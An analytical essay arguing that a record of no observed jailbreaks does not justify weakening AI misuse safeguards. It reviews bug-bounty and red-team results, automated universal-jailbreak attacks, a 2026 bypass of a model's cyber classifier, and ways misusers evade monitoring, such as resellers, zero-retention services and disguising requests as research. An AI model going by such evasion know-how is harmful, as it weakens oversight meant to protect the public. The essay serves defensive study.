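# The Fort Knox argument: can an absence of observed jailbreaks justify weaker AI safeguards?

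## What is the Fort Knox argument, and how does it apply to AI?

The United States keeps much of its gold reserve in a vault at Fort Knox, Kentucky, and nobody has ever robbed it. Removing the guards to save money would still be a mistake, because they are a large part of the reason nobody robs it. The Fort Knox argument applies the same reasoning to AI. AI companies protect their strongest models with safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse. Some of these companies have a clean record, meaning a period with no known cases of successful serious misuse. According to the Fort Knox argument, a clean record under strong safeguards does not show what would happen under weaker ones.

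### Where the example comes from

Economists tell the Fort Knox story to explain the Lucas critique, which holds that patterns observed under one policy may fail under another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The story does not appear in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the 1976 paper by Robert Lucas that gave the critique its name. The paper's three examples are household spending decisions, firms' responses to a tax credit for investment, and the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas wrote that most of the underlying idea was already implicit in the work of Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

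The example was in circulation by July 2007, when the blog post *Jokes and the Lucas Critique* quoted it from an online encyclopedia's entry on the critique. It is unclear who thought of it first. It has since become a stock teaching example. Horan, in *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas*, an essay from the week after Lucas's death, presents it as one that economists "like to cite" and does not credit it to Lucas. Fève (2014), in *The Lucas Critique*, lecture notes for students in Toulouse, moved the scene to the Banque de France in Paris, though the criminals still weigh the costs and benefits of "robbing the fort".

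Nobody has ever attempted to rob Fort Knox, according to *Has anyone ever broken into Fort Knox?*, a short popular-science article from How It Works that lists the checkpoints, armed garrisons and hundreds of tons of concrete, granite and steel a robber would face. The record therefore contains no failed break-ins, and any benefit from the guards comes from discouraging attempts. The part of a safeguard's benefit that comes from attempts nobody makes is its deterrent effect, and the part that comes from making attempts fail is its blocking effect. Some of the people a safeguard deters will give up crime, while others will move to a less guarded target, such as a bank with one guard. That move is called displacement.

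### The inference under attack

The reasoning that the Fort Knox argument opposes has three steps:

1. Nobody knows of any successful serious misuse of the model.
2. So the risk of serious misuse is low.
3. So the developer can reduce the safeguards.

According to the Fort Knox argument, step 3 does not follow from step 2. The record comes from a period with strong safeguards, so it can show at most that the risk is low while they stay in place. Step 3 requires the risk to stay low after the developer relaxes them, when attempts that used to fail might succeed and people who used to stay away might try.

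The inference from step 1 to step 2 has its own problems, because misuse can go unnoticed and a short record is weak evidence. The Fort Knox argument does not depend on these problems, and it would apply equally to a developer with a perfect record and perfect detection.

The conclusion is also fairly modest. The argument is only that an absence of observed break-ins or jailbreaks is not a reason to believe weaker safeguards would be enough. There may be other reasons to believe it, so Fort Knox might still be secure enough with half its guards, and an AI developer might still do well with a looser filter.

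### What the safeguards guard against

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Serious misuse mainly means getting help with biological or chemical weapons, or with cyberattacks. How much a model matters in such cases depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model that could only repeat information available in any library would give very little uplift.

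Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models, could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The motive for cyberattacks is often just money. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said it expected adversaries who could profit from attacks to try to get around its safeguards, SecurityWeek reported.

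People want to loosen safeguards because they block a good deal of legitimate work. The same knowledge often helps both attackers and doctors. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A filter that stops every dangerous biology question will also stop many harmless ones, and when Fable 5 came out, its filter stopped nearly all of them.

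### The layers, and what it takes to get through them

A frontier model, one of the most capable available, usually has several safeguards. Through refusal training, the developer teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Separate automated systems called classifiers read the model's inputs or outputs and block or reroute the dangerous ones. When a request to Fable 5 trips a classifier, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this applies to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. In early data from Anthropic, at least 95% of sessions had no handovers.

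Other layers deal with the user rather than the request. Monitoring lets the developer look for signs that someone is trying to reach dangerous capabilities, and then restrict or ban the account. Access checks keep some capabilities for people the developer has vetted. Trusted access means giving vetted users looser safeguards because the developer has checked their identity and purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single model. The public gets Fable, which has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users can get Mythos. The same model can therefore have both strong and weak safeguards, depending on the user, which has no real parallel at Fort Knox.

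Finally, the developer has to stop anyone from stealing the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work. A thief could use them to run the model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and remove its safeguards, so these models are the obvious place for displaced attackers to go, provided the models are good enough for their purpose.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks are far more useful to an attacker than others. One that extracts a single forbidden answer is often a minor lapse, because making a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps and raises questions the attacker cannot list beforehand. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a forbidden domain, so an attacker who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards there,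 return with each new problem, and pass the technique on.

This is why developers make universal jailbreaks a main target of their testing. Before Fable 5 came out, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. Within a month of the launch, however, a jailbreak had led the United States to put export controls on Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models had returned with a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases.

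### Three claims that a clean record might support

People who cite an absence of observed jailbreaks may mean that the current safeguards are robust enough to stop those who try to beat them, that few people want to misuse the model, or that weaker safeguards would also hold. Only the third claim is a reason to weaken the safeguards, and it does not follow from the first. If robust safeguards have been stopping determined people every week, that is a reason to keep them.

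Robustness alone is hard to establish. Developers test it by red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems or hiring others to do it. Shah and colleagues call it naive to conclude that outsiders cannot do harm because the developer's own testers could not, since a real attacker may put in far more effort. They suggest giving the testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately loosened threshold. A test with a loosened threshold gives some direct evidence about whether attempts would succeed against weaker safeguards, but not about how many more people would make them.

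A lack of interest in misuse would be a much better reason to loosen safeguards. If hardly anyone wants what the safeguards protect, most of the protection is unnecessary. But an absence of observed jailbreaks could mean either that few people are interested or that many are interested and don't try because they expect to fail. Everyone knows that people want gold, so nobody mistakes a lack of robberies at Fort Knox for a lack of interest. It is far less obvious how many people want a biological weapon and would turn to an AI model for help if they thought it would work, so the mistake is more tempting with AI.

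### What "weaker" can mean

Developers usually have options between keeping full safeguards and removing them all. They can loosen a safeguard in at least five ways, and an absence of observed jailbreaks is weaker evidence for the safety of some than of others.

A developer can narrow the range of requests it blocks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, in September 2026 the company began to let ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, but still sent requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) to a weaker model. Partly as a result, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The earlier jailbreak record is almost useless for judging the newly permitted tasks, because the model would not do them for the public at the time. It remains mostly useful for tasks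 that are still blocked, although attackers may now try to pass off a forbidden task as a permitted one.

Making a classifier less sensitive is a different kind of change. Fable 5's biology classifier originally had a wide safety margin, so it blocked some requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it and shrank the margin, which cut the handovers to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, treated this as a loosening, whereas Anthropic presented it as an improvement. Both can be right, because a classifier that has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones can let more requests through without letting more dangerous ones through. If the developer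 only raises the threshold for blocking, more of both will pass, and the Fort Knox argument fully applies. An update may do some of each, and the drop in blocked requests will not show how much of each it did.

Loosening access checks changes who can use the model with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic planned wider programmes for security workers and life scientists with its successor. Good behaviour among the first few hundred carefully chosen users would be weak evidence of how the next ten thousand would behave, especially if the checks had been deterring dishonest people from applying.

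Unlike the other changes, less monitoring also makes the record less reliable. A developer that looks at less of what its users do will find less misuse, so the record may stay clean because nobody is checking. Whether this happens depends on how the monitoring changes. Until a new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so the company does not keep their conversations. Under the new system, the data will sit on the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer will do any human review. Anthropic says the new system will be no worse at detecting misuse. If that is correct, the change affects who holds the evidence but does not weaken the safeguard.

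The developer can also soften the penalties, for instance by sending a warning where it used to close the account. Each request still meets the same refusals and classifiers. The change mostly affects deterrence, although it also lets in repeat offenders whom a ban would have shut out. Of the five changes, it is therefore the most like removing the guards at Fort Knox. A record from the stricter period gives almost no information about how many people would attempt a jailbreak if failure brought only a warning.

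## What does the record of jailbreaks and misuse contain?

The classifiers that keep Anthropic's models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons probably have the best-documented clean record in AI. Anthropic launched an upgraded version of them in May 2025, together with a bug bounty. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak in the nine months or so since then. "Publicly known" here means that someone could readily find the jailbreak by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak".

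Bug bounty participants and outside testers did find jailbreaks in private, including a limited number of universal ones. Anthropic didn't say how many, but by the time it published, it had fixed all except the most recent, though this took longer than it had hoped. Most of the jailbreaks also seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse, although Anthropic had done only limited testing of this.

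Whether a record is clean depends on which events it includes. People make many attempts to get around safeguards, and most fail. Some produce a partial jailbreak, which gets the model to give a few forbidden answers or to answer one narrow kind of request. A small number produce a universal jailbreak. Real-world harm is a separate matter, because a universal jailbreak may never reach anyone who wants to use it, and a model can help with harmful work without being jailbroken.

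### The forecast from May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written for the launch of the classifiers, forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. Over nine months, that would allow for roughly four to eight weeks of exposure, and Anthropic knows of none. The result was well within the forecast, but because the forecast included "or less", no amount of exposure could have been too low to fit it.

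Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to be rare because they were hard to find, and because it would probably notice one that became public and could often fix the problem within one to ten days. In a trial, building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though getting it to users could add days. Actual repairs were slower than expected. The delays did no visible damage while the jailbreaks stayed private, but a public one might have stayed usable for longer than the forecast assumed.

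Another reason was that Anthropic thought the incentives to look for jailbreaks were "likely somewhat limited", because the classifiers cover a fairly small range of uses and people with legitimate work in that range can apply for an exemption. It expected any lack of observed jailbreaks to be partly due to a lack of attempts.

Models without these classifiers have a very different record. Anthropic wrote in both reports that many effective universal jailbreaks are public and widely known for models that rely on refusal training. It expects that without the classifiers, people who wanted sustained help with a weapon could get it relatively easily.

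### How hard people have searched

A lack of observed jailbreaks is stronger evidence if many capable people have tried to find them. Anthropic's maximum bounty for a universal jailbreak rose from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, when more than 100 people a month, on average, were taking part. Participants try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers would normally block, and an automated system judges whether the answers are informative. Jailbreaks that aren't universal earn smaller sums, which keeps more people involved. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders largely depend on Anthropic to learn what they found.

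Successive safeguards have also been tested in separate trials. The figures for the newer classifiers come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026.

| Trial | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, private trial | 405 invited testers, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| First classifiers, public challenge | 339 people got past the first of eight questions | Four people answered all eight |
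| Newer classifiers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, bounty before launch | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The public challenge gives the best sense of how much harder a universal jailbreak is than a partial one. Of the 339 people who got one forbidden answer about chemical weapons, only four, or about 1%, went on to get all eight. Each of them spent at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. Getting all eight answers may not mean having a single method that works on every question, and Anthropic later counted only one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

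On seven of the eight questions, the answers these people extracted contained less of the expected detail than those of an unguarded model. Some of that gap comes from the rules of the challenge. Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had a passing score, so they moved on.

The classifiers in the public challenge were larger than the ones Anthropic deployed in May 2025, and they blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust as a result. Some questions are also easier to jailbreak than others, so an attacker who needs answers to questions other than the eight in the challenge could find the task easier or harder.

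Hours of human effort may be going out of date as a measure anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted over 3,700 hours of human testing against Anthropic's classifiers, with only one fully successful attack. In February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's report, AISI announced a fully automated attack that it believes was the first to succeed against those classifiers, and also the first to succeed against a classifier that OpenAI uses to screen inputs. The attack generates universal jailbreaks, so a well-equipped government team could produce them by machine at a time when Anthropic knew of none that a member of the public could easily find.

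### How other developers compare

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time needed to find them has changed. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, compared two models released six months apart. AISI's team broke the first in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours to break the second. Davies attributed the improvement to developers' effort and investment. Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to jailbreak.

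The gains are also uneven. In one of Davies' comparisons, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Protection also varies between companies, according to a summary of AISI's findings in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

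FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measured that variation in July 2026 by running the same attacks against four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques, then 500 that experts had put together. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

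| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend on a random search, so it measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its sale price. It was $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest domain. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of ordinary searching.

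The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good results, but they apply to a limited set of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model under attack, a class that includes AISI's automated attack. They call the test a minimum standard, and passing it does not guarantee that a model is secure.

Jailbreak results in one domain may not hold in others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

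Partial jailbreaks are much more common. The Next Web reported that Cisco researchers tested 15 models from five developers and got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Success rates ranged from 8% to 88% across the models, so attacks sometimes worked even on the most resistant one. These rates are for single attempts, so they don't show whether anyone could have got steady help over a long project.

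### The June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5

A minor jailbreak may have had the largest consequences of any in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it shut off access for everyone.

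Anthropic then tried to reproduce the findings with weaker models. Several, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only reached the classifiers' safety margin. It distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

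Anthropic is judging its own product here, and Poireault, who reported on the models' return, also relied on Anthropic for the claim that the technique exposed no special abilities. But outsiders can check whether older models find the same bugs. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

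The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The new classifier that blocks the technique also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The first criterion is how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has. A jailbreak that adds nothing is rated zero, however clever the technique. One worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would presumably also score at or near zero if every model tested could do the same thing.

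A developer that counts only severe jailbreaks could report that Fable 5 had none in June 2026. The US government evidently disagreed with that assessment, at least for 18 days. The result of the pre-launch bounty stood throughout.

### Misuse with real victims

The main source on harm outside the laboratory is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes selected cases and does not count all misuse.

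The record contains clear cases of misuse in cybersecurity. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the victim to pay. In another case, they broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers.

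All of this involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the help an attacker can get from them. That may well be right, but the report covers only about two months of general access to Fable 5, allowing for the suspension in June. It therefore documents a short clean record for a heavily guarded model, alongside serious harm from models with lighter safeguards.

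A group in northern Yemen also used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

The biological cases are harder to classify. Anthropic described five, all involving working scientists, and did not claim that any of them intended harm. The company was worried by the combination of research that could help make a weapon, links to state or military institutions, and efforts to hide who was using the model.

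In the first case, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The researchers had reached Claude through a platform that served customers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. In the second case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical.

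Those two cases count in favour of the classifiers. In the other three, the models helped. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unimpeded. The classifiers let these requests through. They target information that would help a novice make a known weapon, and much of this work also had plausible medical uses. Because none of the three cases required a jailbreak, a count of jailbreaks would leave them out.

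Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company treats its biological cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want access to its models and often evade its controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. It believes it is the first company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. If so, the lack of published cases from other developers is very weak evidence that they have none.

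### What detection misses

Anthropic pays outside firms to search the hidden parts of the internet for universal jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and stolen access keys. As of February 2026, these firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic admitted that it could not tell whether there were none to find or the investigators had failed to get into the places where people might share them. The company considers a secret sale unlikely because every buyer would have to keep the jailbreak from Anthropic despite a $45,000 bounty, and would risk being caught buying it.

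A second source of evidence had shrunk. In 2025 Anthropic planned to review conversations afterwards with classifiers too slow or expensive to run in real time, partly to catch jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. The decision may have been sensible, but it left the company with less direct evidence about what it had forecast. In July Anthropic listed offline monitoring among the safeguards for Fable 5, so the change may not have lasted or may not have extended to cybersecurity.

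Some users are hard to detect. In the September cases, resellers passed access on to dozens of customers, so a single account could hide many people. Some of the traffic went through services with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no conversations to review later. Anthropic has also noted that skilled actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and each request can be innocent when read alone. People who openly state a harmful purpose are the easiest to catch and probably the least capable, so the known cases likely overrepresent them.

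Even friendly researchers may not report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that people who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Anthropic opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 around the time the model returned. This should help, but the channel covers only one domain of one model.

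The most serious successful jailbreaks may also leave the least trace. A blocked request is recorded as blocked, but a jailbreak that gets past the classifier looks like a permitted exchange, and anyone who wants to keep using it has good reason to keep it secret. Harm can also take a long time to appear. Anthropic expects a biological weapons project to take months, with dozens of questions spread over weeks or longer, so a few months without visible harm do not rule out an earlier successful jailbreak.

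Finally, a developer can overlook some of the places where its models are used. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company has since raised its rating for that period to low because it had missed the platforms where contractors used its models without the classifiers.

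## How much can a clean record prove about the present safeguards?

A clean record counts in favour of the safeguards in place at the time. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence, contrary to the common saying. Suppose bear tracks are more likely to appear in the snow around a cabin if a bear has visited than if none has. Finding no tracks is then more likely if there was no bear, so someone who looks and finds none should become more confident that no bear came.

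The lack of tracks is evidence only if the person looks, since someone who stays indoors will see none whether or not a bear came. Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who always covers up bear tracks. The person then can't learn from smooth snow whether a bear came. Similarly, a developer's record can stay clean when an attacker has a working jailbreak but keeps it secret.

A clean record is stronger evidence that a safeguard is good when a poor one would probably have been breached and the developer would probably have noticed. An observer might initially think there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is poor. In a year of heavy attack and close monitoring, the chance of a known breach might be 80% for a poor safeguard and 5% for a good one. A clean year then has a probability of 20% if the safeguard is poor and 95% if it is good, so the chance that it is poor falls to 20/(20 + 95),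 or about 17%. With few attackers and little monitoring, the chances of a known breach might be 10% and 1%, and a clean year would lower the observer's estimate only to about 48%.

The opposite mistake is to treat a clean record as a bad sign. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, explains the error. Saboteurs might bide their time, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs. Similarly, people who suspect that secret jailbreaks exist can say that a clean record barely changes their minds, but they can't count it as support for their suspicion.

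Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that a lack of evidence counts as evidence of absence only when people had good reason to expect to find some. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence, yet they still reason from its absence. Brewer defends this reasoning because it gives them a way to investigate related hypotheses. An AI developer's obvious related hypothesis is that its monitoring would have caught a breach.

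### The rule of three

If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this statistical rule for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the rule comes from. In the case of jailbreaks, let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds:

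1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The higher *p* is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

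After 300 failed attempts, the bound is therefore 1%. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 trials, it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique on the basis of one such series.

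A bound of 1% per attempt can also leave a substantial risk over many attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in 69 more attempts would be about 50%.

But the bound is pessimistic, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. However, the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues started by assuming that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and very unlikely to be more than five times as risky. After the 167 clean cases, they estimated the risk at 0.022%, with a 95% bound of 0.11%.

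Nearly all of the difference between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from what they assumed beforehand. They argue that analysts should be candid about their prior knowledge and use it, because deliberately cautious assumptions can backfire in later calculations. For AI safeguards, though, using prior knowledge candidly may raise the estimate, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

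### Successes that nobody notices

The calculation so far holds only if the developer notices every success. If it notices only a fraction *d* of them, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the developer finds out is *p* × *d*. The rule of three gives a bound of 3/*n* on that product, so the bound on *p* is 3/(*d* × *n*). After 300 attempts with no known success, the bound is 2% if the developer notices half of all successes, and 10% if it notices one in ten.

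The developer can't work out *d* from the clean record, and an average value of *d* can also be misleading. A developer might catch half of all successful jailbreaks because it catches nearly all the clumsy attackers and hardly any of the skilled ones. The 2% figure would then be much too low for the skilled attackers, whom the developer most needs to stop.

### Attempts that are not independent trials

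Many attackers copy one another. When a technique spreads online, hundreds of people may try it, and if it fails for the first of them it will probably fail for the rest. Repeats have some value, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, but they are worth far less than new ideas. If every repeat gave the same result as the first try, only the number of distinct techniques would matter:

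| Distinct techniques in 300 failed attempts | 95% upper bound on the chance that a technique works |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 95% |

A large count of attempts can therefore be misleading. The 198,000 attempts in the trial of Anthropic's newer classifiers would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below about 1 in 66,000 if all the attempts had been independent. But the testers made almost two attempts per minute of recorded work, so it is very unlikely that most of them were new ideas.

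Unskilled attackers cause a similar problem. If 290 of the 300 attempts came from people who would have failed against almost any safeguard, the record contains only ten attempts by people who might have succeeded. The bound for skilled attackers is then 26% again, even if those ten attempts all used different methods.

The rule also requires the chance of success to stay the same from one attempt to the next, but attackers can learn from failure. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords at random from a fixed list and never repeats a guess. Each failure helps the attacker by ruling out a password, and the attacker could even sell the list of failed guesses to someone else. Suppose there are 1,000 possible passwords and the first 900 guesses have failed. The rule of three would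 put the chance of success per guess at 0.33% or less, but the next guess has a 1% chance, and the attacker is certain to get in within the next 100 guesses.

Later attempts may also become less likely to work, because attackers usually try their most promising ideas first. Littlewood and colleagues thought that the two tendencies might sometimes roughly cancel out, making a constant rate a reasonable approximation, but they left this question to experiments. They were more confident that attackers would come up with methods that neither the attackers nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

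### Why effort is a better measure than time

A system can go for years without a security breach if nobody attacks it. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort attackers put in, which includes money, time, skill, experience and practice on other systems. Engineers similarly measure a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system by its failures per demand, because a year in which no shutdown was needed doesn't test the system.

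This approach centers on *R*(*e*) = *P*(*E* > *e*), the probability that the effort *E* needed for the next breach exceeds *e*. If breaches occur at a constant rate per hour of attack, the rule of three also applies, and the upper bound on the rate after *e* hours with no breach is 3/*e* per hour. For the roughly 1,000 hours of the bounty on Fable 5, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. The result was therefore compatible with similar testers needing an average of about two months of full-time work to find one.

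A year without observed jailbreaks may include little serious effort to break the safeguard. Suppose thousands of curious users try a few prompts each, but capable attackers spend only 20 hours on serious attempts. The clean record then supports an upper bound no tighter than about one breach per seven hours of effort by capable attackers. To forecast breaches over time, a developer has to know both how well the safeguard withstands a given amount of effort and how much effort people will spend.

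Adding up the hours can also hide how attackers divided them. In the simplest model, a thousand people working for one hour each are equivalent to one person working for a thousand hours, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted was realistic. Anthropic's public challenge supports their doubt, since everyone who got through all eight questions took at least 33 hours. A thousand separate one-hour attempts would probably have produced no such success unless the participants had shared what they learned.

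Effort is harder to measure than time. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* treats it as a complex variable that includes the attacker's education, skill and experience. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments on the problems of measuring it in *Towards operational measures of computer security*. An hour of an expert's time and an hour of a beginner's are different amounts of effort, and automated attacks make hours even less suitable as a unit. Money may be a better unit for automated attacks. FAR.AI's estimates of what a random search for a jailbreak would cost are one such measure.

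### Why long failure-free operation is not enough

Even a long record of real use can't show that failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied this problem for software whose failure can kill people, such as software in aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, someone with no prior knowledge of it should put the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

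The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Someone would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before it had an even chance of lasting another billion. By the same formula, Anthropic's nine months without a publicly known universal jailbreak would give an even chance of another nine months without one, but a 90% chance of only one more month. This calculation leaves out everything else Anthropic knew about its classifiers, and it generously treats time as a good measure of how much they were attacked.

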